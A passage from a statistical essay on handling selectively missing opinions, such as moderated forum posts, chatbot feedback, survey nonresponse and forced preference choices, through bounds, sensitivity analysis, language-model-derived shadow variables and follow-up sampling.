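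The test was also favourable to the method. The method assumed that 7% of satisfied users respond, which is exactly the middle of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulation drew their response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that they calibrated this figure for the simulation. They argue that a company could get similar figures from its own counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, but those counts are the same data that left three unknowns. They calculate that if users give two thumbs down for every thumbs up, dissatisfied users are 0.9 times as likely to respond as satisfied users if 30% of users are satisfied, and 4.7 times as likely if 70% are. They choose a figure in between by assuming that about half of users are satisfied.

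Knowledge from outside the feedback would be more useful. For instance, a company could survey a random sample of users once, asking whether they were satisfied, and compare their answers with their clicks. It could reuse the resulting response rates for later versions of the chatbot as long as people kept responding in the same way. A forum could do the same until its moderators or rules changed.

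Even with well-chosen figures, the corrected estimates were imprecise. In 50 repetitions of the main test, the model's 95% intervals always contained the true share but were typically 40 points wide. Reweighting by topic gave intervals about 6 points wide, but none of the 50 contained the true share.

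## The view that only ranges should be reported

When response rates were known only roughly, the chatbot-feedback model produced intervals that were typically 40 points wide. Some economists and statisticians think a wide interval is often the right result. They would report the identified range, which is every answer that fits the data and their assumptions, instead of picking one. Most analysts would count intervals this wide as a failure.

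### What a single number costs

The economist Manski worked out such ranges for selectively missing data in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989) and has defended them ever since, most recently in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). The argument rests on what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which is that the more an analyst assumes, the less reason there is to believe the result.

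In the invented forum, reweighting gave 68% approval and the shadow-variable method gave 50%, using the same surviving posts and the same question asked on joining. Each figure is only as believable as the assumption behind it, and it's impossible to tell from the posts which assumption is right. Manski calls reporting one such figure as if it were established "incredible certitude". He attributes it to incentives, because the scientific community rewards strong findings and the public wants definite advice. People who disagree about the filter can also still agree on a range based on weak assumptions.

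In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to assuming that data are missing at random, because this picks out one possible set of missing views regardless of the subject. They also object to the Bayesian alternative of assigning probabilities to different filters, because analysts commonly have little basis for choosing the probabilities. The chatbot-feedback model is open to this objection, since its response rates depended on a guess that about half of users were satisfied. The objection is weaker when an analyst has measured response rates in a similar group.

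### The range without assumptions

The simplest range assumes nothing about the missing views. The true share of approval has two parts:

true share = (approval among seen × fraction seen) + (approval among missing × fraction missing)

In the forum, 260 of the 1,000 members have a surviving post, and 190 of those 260 approve, which is 19% of all members. The other 740 could all disapprove or all approve, so the true share lies between 19% and 93%. The width of the range always equals the share of members without a surviving post, here 74%, whatever the surviving posts contain.

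| Target population | What the analyst has | Range for approval | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | Surviving posts and the number of members | 19% to 93% | 50% |
| All members | The same, plus the text of every removed post | 20% to 90% | 50% |
| Members who posted | Surviving posts and removal markers | 63% to 77% | 67% |

Recovering every removed post narrows the range for all members by only 4 points, because 700 of the 740 missing members never wrote anything. If the target is only the members who posted, the views of 40 out of 300 are missing, and the range is much narrower.

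The calculation requires a count of the missing views. An outsider who doesn't know how many members the forum has can't put any limits on the members' overall approval, since there could be any number of silent members. Even the range for posters assumes that all 40 markers replaced posts about the proposal, and readers can't tell from a marker whether it did.

Recorded characteristics don't narrow the range at this stage. In the forum with 600 long-standing members and 400 newcomers, approval is between 30% and 90% in the first group and between 2.5% and 92.5% in the second. Averaging these in proportion to membership gives 19% to 91%, the same range an analyst would get by ignoring the groups. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) prove the general result for opinion polls, that weighting by background characteristics can't reduce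 the possible bias if nothing is known about the people who did not respond.

An analyst can calculate a range for an average only if the values have limits, as ratings from 1 to 5 do. A post's score on Reddit has no upper limit, so a few missing posts could raise the average score by any amount. The analyst can still calculate a range for the share of posts that score above 10.

These ranges can be useful even when many people are missing. A 1988 draft of Manski's article uses a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had one, the share with a home was 20%, and if all of them did, it was 59%. This range doesn't settle whether most of the men were still homeless, but it rules out the possibility that almost none had found homes.

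Polls are a harder case. Dominitz and Manski examined a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 of them, about 1.4%, responded. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the 98.6% who didn't respond, the result becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

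Manski reports that in 1954 William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case analysis of surveys, but that by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski answers that researchers should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. A margin of 49 points is useless for predicting an election, but it shows that nearly everything the poll seems to reveal about the electorate comes from assuming that people who don't answer resemble people who do.

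### Assumptions that narrow the range

Many assumptions narrow the range without reducing it to a single number. One is that the missing views differ from the observed ones by no more than some limit. Dominitz and Manski show that if Trump's support among nonrespondents was between 30% and 70%, the poll's margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If his support among nonrespondents was 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5% with a margin of error of 5.1 points.

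The limits need evidence of their own, which may have the same defect. Dominitz and Manski base the limits of 30% and 70% on a survey by the Pew Research Center, which found that about two thirds of voters identify with one of the two parties, split almost evenly between them. That survey had a cumulative response rate of 4%.

An analyst of the forum might be confident only about the direction of the filter. If people who disapprove are at least as likely to go missing as people who approve, approval among the missing members can't exceed the 73% among those seen. This assumption, called monotone selection, narrows the range from 19–93% to 19–73%. If the analyst also assumes that approval among the missing is at most 40 points lower than among the seen, the range is 43–73%. Reducing that limit to 20 points gives 58–73%, which excludes the true share because approval among the missing is actually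 42%, or 31 points lower. The 20-point limit is therefore wrong, even though it is a much weaker assumption than no difference at all.

Exclusion restrictions can also narrow a range without assuming a normal curve. If several groups have the same true share, that share must lie in every group's range, and so in their overlap. For example, a queue might randomly divide the forum's posts between two moderators, one strict about disapproval and the other strict about approval.

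| | Strict about disapproval | Strict about approval |
|---|---|---|
| Posts received | 150 | 150 |
| Approving posts that survive | 92 | 60 |
| Disapproving posts that survive | 23 | 49 |
| Posts removed | 35 | 41 |
| Range for approval before moderation | 61% to 85% | 40% to 67% |

Each range is more than 20 points wide, but they overlap only between 61% and 67%. Two moderators with opposite leanings can therefore be more informative than two who remove the same things. In Manski's medical example, three clinicians' records give survival ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for similar patients. The overlap is 50–60%, and it would be the same without the narrowest range, 40–70%. If the ranges didn't overlap and chance couldn't explain the gap, the analyst would know that the groups were not alike.

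### Trimming for unequal attrition

Different assumptions help when we want to estimate a policy's effect on a group of people and some of them have since left. Lee developed a method for this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, a 2005 working paper that was published in a journal in 2009. Suppose the forum randomly assigns 1,000 new members to light moderation and 1,000 to strict moderation, then asks everyone still there a year later about the proposal.

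| | Light moderation | Strict moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Members assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Members who stay | 750 (75%) | 600 (60%) |
| Approval among those who stay | 450 (60%) | 420 (70%) |

Strict moderation seems to raise approval by 10 points, but it may only have driven out people who disapprove. Lee's method assumes that the policy pushes everyone in the same direction, so nobody who would leave under light moderation would stay under strict moderation. Of the 750 people who stay under light moderation, 600 would then have stayed under either policy, and strict moderation would have driven out the other 150, or 20%.

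The analyst doesn't know which 150 they are, so she considers the two extreme cases. If all of them approve, removing them leaves 300 approving members out of 600, or 50%. If all of them disapprove, it leaves 450 out of 600, or 75%. Strict moderation therefore changed approval by between −5 and +20 points among people who would stay under either policy. The apparent increase of 10 points could be entirely due to departures.

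The width of a trimmed range depends on the difference in attrition between the groups, not on the total amount. Lee used the method to study Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people that the government had evaluated in a randomised experiment. Wages were missing for everyone without a job, which was about 54% of participants in week 90. The estimated effect on wages that week still lay between 4.2% and 4.3%, because the programme and control groups had nearly equal employment rates, so almost nobody had to be trimmed. After four years the range was −2% to 9%. The worst-case range, with no assumptions about the missing wages, was −74% to 80%.

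The assumption that everyone responds in the same direction is doubtful on a forum. Strict moderation may drive out people whose posts it removes, but it may keep others who would have left because of abuse. The two groups of 600 would then contain different kinds of people. The method also excludes members who would leave under either policy or only under the strict one, so it can't recover the views of the original population.

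### Varying the retention ratio

An analyst who can't defend any particular limit can try several and report how the answer changes. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. For the forum it needs only the rule from the beginning, turned around:

true odds = observed odds ÷ assumed retention ratio

The observed odds are 190 to 70, or 2.71.

| Assumed retention ratio (approval ÷ disapproval) | Implied approval |
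|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 2.71 | 50% |
| 4 | 40% |

The tipping point is the value at which a conclusion changes. It is 2.71 for the conclusion that most members approve and 1.81 for the conclusion that at least 60% do. An analyst can report that most members approve unless approving views were at least 2.71 times as likely to survive as disapproving ones. Readers can then judge whether a filter that strong is plausible.

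Paul Rosenbaum developed another way to set up this exercise, for studies that compare treated and untreated people without randomising them. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect the odds of treatment to overturn a result. An analyst could apply it to the forum by choosing a single limit, Γ, and letting the retention ratio take any value between 1/Γ and Γ. A limit of 2 gives approval between 58% and 84%, and the range first includes 50% when Γ reaches 2.71.

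James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Daniel Scharfstein put the unknown part of the filter into an equation for the chance of being seen. In a simple version,

log [ P(seen) / P(missing) ] = h + γ × (1 if the member approves, 0 if not)

The analyst chooses γ, which can't be estimated from the data, and then estimates h from the data. Setting γ to 0 assumes that the views are missing at random and gives 73% approval, while setting it to 1.33 gives 50%. In a fuller model, h can vary with recorded characteristics, so the analyst can correct for those in the usual way and vary only γ, the part that depends on opinion.

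In a pattern-mixture model, the analyst instead assumes an approval rate, m, for the missing people and calculates the total as 19% + 74% × m. Most members approve if m is above 42%. This is the same tipping point as a retention ratio of 2.71, but a moderator may find it easier to judge whether more than 42% of silent members approve than a ratio of two probabilities.

A tipping point is not a probability, and a large one can give false reassurance. In the invented forum, two more modest differences, one in posting and one in moderation, produce a ratio of 2.71 that may sound extreme.

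Evidence from outside the surviving posts can limit the ratio. The number of members already limits it a little. With 740 members missing, the ratio must lie between 0.20 and 11.6, so approval could be anywhere from 93% down to 19%. Measured differences in removal and silence can narrow this range much further. If moderators' records put the ratio for moderation at 1.36, and a survey put the ratio for posting between 1.5 and 2.5, the overall ratio would lie between 2.04 and 3.4, and approval between 44% and 57%. That range doesn't establish which side has a majority, but it rules out the 73% that the surviving posts suggest.

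### Measurements from language models

Even a crude shadow variable can narrow the range. Suppose each of a forum's 1,000 members holds one of three opinions about a proposal, and all of them answered a yes-or-no question when they joined.

| | Said yes on joining | Said no on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving approving posts | 128 | 32 |
| Surviving undecided posts | 10 | 10 |
| Surviving disapproving posts | 24 | 56 |
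| Members with no surviving post | 378 | 362 |

Approving posts are 160 of the 260 that survive, or 62%. Let a, u and d be the number of missing members for each surviving post that is approving, undecided or disapproving. If the earlier answer affects survival only through current opinion, then

128a + 10u + 24d = 378

32a + 10u + 56d = 362

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, but none of the unknowns can be negative, so a must lie between 0.17 and 1.95. The true number of approving members is therefore between 187 and 472, or 19% to 47%. Without the joining question, the range would be 16% to 90%. The analyst still doesn't know the exact share (40% in this example) but can be sure, if the assumption holds, that the apparent majority is false.

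Chen and colleagues generalise this calculation to customer ratings. They use language models to produce what they call weak shadow variables from conversations between customers and an automated service. The only requirement is that the model's measurement of a conversation provides no further information about who leaves a rating once the true rating and recorded characteristics are known. The measurement can be inaccurate or biased. Both a perfect prediction of the rating and random noise would meet this condition, although noise wouldn't narrow the range.

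For ratings from 1 to 5, let α(f, y) be the proportion of all customers who gave rating y and whose conversation received measurement f. Let β(f) be the proportion who gave no rating and received measurement f, and let w(y) be the number of missing customers for each observed one with rating y. The lowest possible average rating comes from solving this problem:

minimise Σ y × α(y) × [1 + w(y)]

subject to Σ α(f, y) × w(y) = β(f) for every f, and w(y) ≥ 0 for every y

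Both sums run over the ratings y, and α(y) is the total of α(f, y) over all measurements. Replacing "minimise" with "maximise" gives the highest possible average. Both problems are linear programs, which computers solve quickly. If customers differ in recorded ways, the analyst solves both problems for each type of customer and averages the results. An analyst with several measurements can add each one's equations, which may narrow the range and cannot widen it.

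With real data, the proportions are estimates, and the equations may contradict one another slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore allow small violations at a penalty. They also show that the ordinary bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can be unreliable here. In a simulation, its 90% upper confidence bounds for the low end of the range were correct only 82% of the time. Repeatedly analysing much smaller subsamples came closer to 90%.

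To test the method, they used 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations from the retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They treated these ratings as the truth and simulated which customers would leave one. For each conversation, they picked one of 2,000 descriptions of people at random and asked a language model acting as that person how likely it was to leave a rating. They then had a model judge the conversations using 12 prompts. The prompts asked it to take the view of that particular customer, a typical customer or a neutral auditor, and to rate the exchange overall, rate how well the service handled it, or assess whether the service solved the problem.

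The measurements narrowed the range for the average rating by about 89%, from 2.05 points wide to 0.23 on average. The middle of the range was off from the true average by 0.06 points, an error around 41% smaller than that of classical methods for data missing not at random. Auditors' judgements gave slightly narrower ranges than imitations of the customer (0.22 against 0.26), and yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest, at 0.16.

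The reduction is impressive, but the unassisted range was easy to narrow. A width of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5 means that about half the ratings were missing, and the unassisted range allows for all of them being 1s, although the annotators gave a 1 to only 2 of the 3,300 conversations. A narrow range is also useful only if it contains the true average, and the results for these conversations cover the width and the accuracy of the midpoint but not how often the ranges contained that average.

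The key assumption would fail if the measurement picked up something about the customer that affects whether they respond. For instance, talkative customers may write in a way that a model scores highly, and may also leave more ratings than quieter customers who were equally satisfied. The simulation mostly excludes this problem because it assigned each conversation a random personality, regardless of who wrote it. Even so, when GPT-5.4-mini simulated the responses, a statistical test rejected the assumption for nearly half of the combinations of prompt and measuring model. The violations were small, since for every prompt the chance of responding differed by less than 4.5 percentage points, on average, between customers with the same true rating but different measurements.

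Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human survey respondents and found that the models often answered too consistently. Giving the models richer personal profiles improved some models' predictions and worsened others'. The JD.com results therefore show that the method can work when its assumption nearly holds, but they don't show how close the assumption is to holding for real customers.

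Chen and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis for such failures. Among customers with the same true rating, it lets the odds of not responding vary with the measurement, by a factor of up to e^ρ from their overall level. The original assumption holds when ρ is 0, and the range widens as ρ increases. An analyst can report the value of ρ at which a conclusion stops holding, as with the retention ratio.

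### Choosing with only a range

A common objection to ranges is that somebody eventually has to act. A forum's owners must adopt the proposal or reject it, and a range from 19% to 93% doesn't settle which they should do.

Decision theory offers several rules for choosing without a single estimate. Manski favours minimax regret, which means picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative. Suppose the owners want to please as many members as possible. If they adopt the proposal and only 19% approve, they please 19% when they could have pleased 81% by rejecting it, a regret of 62 points. If they reject it and 93% approve, the regret is 86 points (93 minus 7). Under this rule, they should therefore adopt it.

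| Range for approval | Largest regret if adopted | Largest regret if rejected | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% to 93% (no assumptions) | 62 points | 86 points | Adopt |
| 19% to 73% (monotone selection) | 62 points | 46 points | Reject |
| 44% to 57% (outside evidence on the ratio) | 11 points | 14 points | Adopt |

Here the rule means adopting the proposal if the midpoint of the range is above 50%. Dominitz and Manski also recommend the midpoint as an estimate, because it minimizes the worst-case error. For the range from 19% to 93%, the midpoint of 56% can be off by at most 37 points, while the surviving share of 73% can be off by as much as 54. But the midpoint isn't necessarily the most likely value. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the range was 3.893 to 4.132 and the true average was 3.900, almost at the bottom.

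The owners can reduce the largest possible regret further if they can adopt the proposal in only some parts of the forum. With the range from 19% to 93%, and assuming that opinion is similar throughout the forum, they would adopt it for 58% of members, which would lower the largest possible regret from 62 points to 36. Manski derives a similar rule for dividing patients between two treatments when doctors don't know which is better.

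The main weakness of minimax regret is that it gives great weight to the ends of a range, which are often its least plausible values. In the table, adding the assumption of monotone selection reversed the decision by excluding values above 73%, and would have done so even if nobody had thought those values likely. A Bayesian would give the ends of the range less weight, but would have to choose probabilities. Manski acknowledges that rules like minimax regret can make a decision reasonable but can't show that it is the best one.

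Training a model on people's choices repeats this problem for every comparison, because each has its own range. Some ranges still show which answer people prefer. If 73% of surviving choices favour answer A over answer B, the difference in utility appears to be 1. If the retention ratio is between 0.5 and 2, the true difference lies between 0.31 and 1.69, so people prefer A at any ratio in that range. If 60% of surviving choices favour A, the same ratios put the difference between −0.29 and 1.10, so people could prefer either answer. A developer could train on the settled comparisons and collect new judgements on the uncertain ones. Discarding the uncertain ones would add another filter, which would remove the questions on which people are most evenly divided.

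Regret can also help decide whether new judgements are worth collecting. With the range of 44% to 57%, the forum's owners can't lose more than 11 points by adopting the proposal, so even a perfect survey could improve the result by no more than that. With the range of 19% to 93%, a perfect survey could improve the result by as much as 62 points.

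## The view that different data must be collected

Reweighting, selection models and ranges all depend on assumptions about views that nobody has seen, and some statisticians would rather collect a few of those views. In the invented forum, whether approval is 50% or 73% depends on the share of the 740 unseen members who approve. That share is 42%, and a few dozen honest answers from them would give a rough idea of it. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) makes the same case for panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly. A panel's own data can't show whether dropout has biased the results, so checking for bias requires data from outside the panel.

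New data have gaps too. How much they help depends on how large those gaps are and on which stage of loss (moderation, silence or departure) the new data cover.

### Recording posts before moderators act

Researchers who copy posts before moderators remove them can compare the removed posts with those left up. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, did this on 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts automatically, while the censors mostly read posts by hand and took up to a day to remove them. The software then revisited each post to see whether it was still there. The researchers collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors had removed about 13% of posts.

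To find out what the censors wanted, the researchers identified 87 sudden surges of discussion and the event behind each one. When the event involved protest, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests, the removal rate was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge than at other times. When the event was a government policy or other news, the rate was slightly lower than usual. Whether a post supported or criticised the state made no measurable difference. Censors removed about 80% of both supportive and critical posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou, and about 10% of both about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices.

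King and colleagues concluded that the censors were trying to stop people from organising, not to protect the government from criticism. The censors suppressed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds out to buy salt. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed at high rates all the time. Someone who saw only the removed posts would have found plenty of criticism of the government and could easily have mistaken it for the reason for their removal.

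In these results, critical and supportive posts within a topic survived at nearly the same rate, so moderation hardly changed the balance of opinion among the posts that had appeared. Moderation would still distort the overall balance across topics if critics wrote mostly about protests, but an analyst who knew how many posts each topic originally had could correct this by reweighting the topics.

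*Dilemma of Criticism*, an article on the same subject, cites research that disputes this account of the censors' aims and argues that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. King and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses self-censorship and any post blocked before they could download it.

### Posts that never appear

King, Pan and Roberts later measured some of what they had missed. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), their assistants wrote 1,200 posts by hand and submitted them to 100 Chinese social media sites between April and July 2013, using two accounts on each site. The researchers randomly assigned each account either to support the government on a protest-related event and criticise it on an unrelated policy, or to do the reverse. They also set up their own website inside China, which gave them access to the censorship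 software that Chinese sites use and to support staff whose job was to explain it.

Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some posts for review before publication. They held 40% of all the posts submitted, and 63% of those never appeared. About a quarter of all posts therefore never became visible, and the 2013 study could not have recorded any like them.

In this case the gap did not overturn the earlier conclusion, though nobody could have known that from posts that had already appeared. Writing about a protest-related event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, and supporting or criticising the government again made little difference. Almost none of the protest effect came from automatic review, which seems to have relied on crude keyword matching and held back slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it.

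An experiment like this measures the filter directly, without needing an exclusion restriction or a normal curve. An analyst of the invented forum could submit 100 approving and 100 disapproving posts and count how many survive. But the experimenters decide how the posts are written. If moderators remove more disapproving posts because disapproving members tend to be ruder, equally polite test posts will survive equally often, giving a retention ratio of 1 instead of the 1.36 for members' real posts. Test posts are therefore better for learning what moderators object to than for correcting a count of opinions, unless they closely imitate the tone of real posts. They also can't show what silent members think.

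### The loss of Reddit's archives

Researchers used to be able to use outside archives to look up Reddit posts that moderators had removed. Baker and Kadiyala describe how this became much harder. Pushshift, the most important of these archives, closed to the public in 2023 after a dispute with Reddit over its data terms, and later reopened only to moderators, who can see data from their own communities. Reddit also prohibits distributing deleted content. As a result, other researchers can no longer reproduce many earlier studies. The Internet Archive still holds copies of Reddit pages, but even for popular communities the copies are often months apart.

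To capture posts before moderators act, Baker and Kadiyala's replacement for the old archives records new posts as they appear, then checks them for changes at regular intervals, as the 2018 study of Reddit's norms did. It can also record details that the archives lacked, such as who moderates a community. In a three-day test that followed 1,807 users, checks planned for every 24 hours were off by an average of 34 seconds.

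The system cannot recover anything from before a study began, and Reddit's limit of 144,000 requests a day means researchers must choose between following more posts and checking them more often. Each team must also collect its own data, because the system does not share what it collects. Following individual people has also become harder because, according to Archive Team, a group that preserves websites, Reddit has let users hide their posting history since June 2025, even when the posts are public.

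Researchers who record data as events happen can also note what else is going on, which a later download would not capture. Archive Team reports that some moderators marked their communities' entire content as removed during a protest against Reddit in June 2023. Someone who collected those markers later might mistake them for thousands of separate judgements about posts.

### Following up the silent

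Most of the invented forum's missing views belong to the 700 members who never posted, and no recording system can capture those views, so somebody has to ask for them. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946), Hansen and Hurwitz worked out how to do this without asking everyone. Their method, two-phase sampling, begins with a cheap questionnaire by post. Interviewers then visit a random sample of the people who didn't reply, and each person they interview represents several others.

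On the forum, the surviving posts can take the place of the cheap questionnaire. If researchers interview a random 100 of the 740 unseen members, each stands for 7.4 members. About 42 will approve, so the estimate is

(190 + 42 × 7.4) / 1,000 = 50%

with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. A random sample of the whole membership would need nearly twice as many interviews to be as accurate, because the 260 members with surviving posts have already given their views.

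This calculation assumes that all 100 people answer. If some refuse, the analyst is again missing views and can only give a range, unless she assumes something about the views of those who refused.

| Answers from the 100 | Of those, approve | Estimated approval | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 50% | none |
| 60 | 25 | 38% to 67% | 30 points |
| 40 | 17 | 32% to 76% | 44 points |

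The ranges in the table leave out sampling error. With 60 answers, the range is still much narrower than the analyst's initial range of 19% to 93%, and it excludes the misleading 73%. With 40 answers, it no longer excludes 73%.

Surveys have achieved very different response rates at the follow-up stage. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes two American surveys in which about 40% of the people selected for follow-up took part. The 2004 General Social Survey pursued a random half of its 2,171 undecided or unreachable households for about ten more weeks. The people it gained were more likely to be Democrats than those who had answered early.

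A survey of nurses did much better. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) reports that only 27% of about 100,000 nurses in California and 39% of about 65,000 in Pennsylvania returned the original questionnaire. The researchers then randomly chose 1,300 of the nurses who had not replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91% of them.

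| | First respondents | Follow-up respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Men, California | 6.0% | 10.6% |
| Filipino nurses, California | 10.0% | 15.8% |
| Job satisfaction, California (1 = very satisfied, 4 = least) | 1.83 | 1.79 |
| Burnout, California (1 = never, 7 = most) | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Burnout, Pennsylvania (same scale) | 3.24 | 3.37 |
| Rating of hospital, both states | no difference | no difference |

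The two groups differed in sex and national origin but had mostly similar opinions of their work. A sample can therefore have the wrong proportion of men and still give the right answer about burnout, which is a reason not to judge samples by their demographics. Matching demographics don't guarantee accuracy either. The forum's surviving posts overstate approval by 23 points, however closely the posters resemble the other members in age or sex.

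Where the first nurses to respond turned out to be typical, adding a small follow-up sample only made the estimates noisier. For the hospital ratings, the combined estimate had more than four times the error of the original one. Researchers can't know in advance whether this will happen, since they need the follow-up to find out whether the first responses were biased. But they can limit the expense by keeping the follow-up sample small. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how Statistics Canada did this twice in the Canadian Social Survey, restricting telephone follow-up to a random part of the sample.

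### Refreshment samples

A single follow-up shows what people think now. To learn how opinions change, researchers need to question the same people, called a panel, more than once, and some of them will stop answering. A refreshment sample is a new random sample of people from the same population, who answer the same questions at the same time as a later round of the panel.

Suppose all 1,000 members of another forum answer a survey about a proposal, and 500 of them approve of it. A year later, only 650 answer again. The analyst can see the first column of this table but not the second.

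| View in the first and second year | Still answering | Stopped answering |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, approve | 320 | 80 |
| Approve, disapprove | 50 | 50 |
| Disapprove, approve | 80 | 20 |
| Disapprove, disapprove | 200 | 200 |

Of the 650 who still answer, 62% approve in the second year. Weighting them by their first answers lowers this to 58%, but the true figure is 50%, because people who disapprove in the second year are more likely to stop answering, whatever they thought before. A large refreshment sample would show the 50% directly.

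The new sample does not show how many people changed their minds, because its members were not asked the year before. The analyst knows that 130 of the 350 people who stopped answering had approved at first, and can now work out that 100 of the 350 approve in the second year, but not how many of those 100 were among the 130. Between 80 and 180 of the original 500 approvers, or 16% to 36%, could therefore have turned against the proposal. Even the low end of that range is above the 14% found among those who still answer.

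Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (1998), in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples*, a paper that appeared in *Econometrica* in 2001, showed that one further assumption is enough to settle it. In the version for two yes-or-no answers, it is

log [ P(answers again) / P(stops) ] = a + b × (first view) + c × (second view)

where each view counts as 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The effects of the two views add up, and no extra term applies to people who hold a particular combination of them. In the example, only one way of filling in the second column satisfies this equation and the known totals. It is the correct one, with 100 people, or 20%, turning against the proposal.

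The equation also helps with the choice between reweighting and shadow variables. Reweighting by the first answer assumes that c is zero, so that the current view has no effect of its own, while treating the first answer as a shadow variable assumes that b is zero. With a refreshment sample, the analyst can estimate both b and c. Deng and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated datasets where attrition depended on current views. The 95% intervals from the additive model contained the true values in 93% to 99% of the datasets, while the intervals from a model that assumed the data were missing at random never contained three of those values. However, the simulated data satisfied the additive assumption, which no refreshment sample can test.

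In practice, some people invited into a refreshment sample also refuse. Deng and colleagues applied the method to a 2007–2008 poll by the Associated Press and Yahoo News, which asked Americans how much thought they had given to the presidential candidates. In October 2008, 65% of the remaining panel members answered "a lot", compared with 72% of a refreshment sample. The model therefore implied that the people who had dropped out of the panel were unusually interested in the election, which contradicts earlier research.

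One explanation is that the pollsters had paid reluctant members extra to stay, and these members were often less interested. But people who agree to join a political survey a month before an election may also be more interested than average. In that case the refreshment sample was biased, and the correction made the estimate worse. Deng and colleagues treated refusals in the refreshment sample as ignorable, and say they had little evidence for or against this assumption.

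Forums pose an additional problem because members may leave the forum as well as the panel. A refreshment sample of current members can't restore the original population, because it excludes everyone who has left the forum. To learn those people's views, researchers need contact details collected while they were still members.

### Letting people decline to choose

A view can also be lost when someone answers, if the question gave them no way to express it. People who compare two chatbot answers often have to pick one, even if they think the answers are equally good or can't be compared, so a forced choice looks like a preference.

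Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such forced choices can reveal. They assume that a person without a preference picks at random, so that

share choosing A = share who prefer A + ½ × share with no preference

If people must choose between A and B and 60% choose A, it may be that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. It may also be that 20% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 80% have no preference and split evenly. More forced choices would only measure the 60% more precisely. If people can abstain, the analyst sees directly how many prefer A, how many prefer B, and how many have no preference.

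People who do choose may be inconsistent, so abstention does not explain all disagreement. Researchers can detect inconsistency by asking the same person the same question twice. Three groups that each split evenly between A and B show why both changes are needed.

| | Everyone wavers between A and B | Half firmly prefer A, half B | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices of A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
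| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person, asked twice, gives different answers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People abstain if allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Asking people the same question repeatedly reveals the firm division in the middle column, and letting them abstain reveals the absence of preference in the last one. A developer might average out the answers if people waver, offer each camp a different answer if they are firmly divided, or ask a clearer question if nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices from anonymous people can't show which of these situations the developer faces.

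The proof is simple and convincing, but the remedy is less certain in practice. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on artificial data that followed their model. Real people forced to choose may favour whichever answer comes first or is longer, and then even the average preference isn't identifiable. If people can abstain, some may do so to save effort, and an abstention could mean a tie, a refusal, or that the person finds the two answers impossible to compare. People who see a question again may also remember what they said before.

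The number of answers needed is another obstacle. By the paper's bound, estimating the share with no preference to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 185 answers to the same question, and most preference datasets have at most one per question. Developers could collect that many answers for a small set of questions, but they would then have to assume that other questions are similar.

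### Privacy and the effects of asking

Every method in this section requires learning something that people or platforms left out of the record, sometimes for good reasons. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* found that images in posts removed by moderators could remain visible through the moderators' comment histories. Some were sexual images that moderators had taken down because they appeared to show minors. When authors deleted their own posts, the images seemed to disappear completely. An archive of removed posts could undo that protection for people who never agreed to be in a study.

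Authors who delete a post may want it forgotten, as Reagle's interviewees did when they worried that an acquaintance would find it. If researchers respect this by dropping every deleted post, their data will again contain only posts that survived, and on the advice forums that Reagle studied they would lose about half of the submissions. As a compromise, they could classify each post when it appears, record later whether it survived, and erase the text and the author's name. That is enough to calculate a retention ratio, but nobody can check the classifications afterwards or use the data to answer a new question.

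Baker and Kadiyala chose a different compromise, a system that can collect posts that later disappear but does not publish them. This limits the exposure but also makes it harder for others to check a study.

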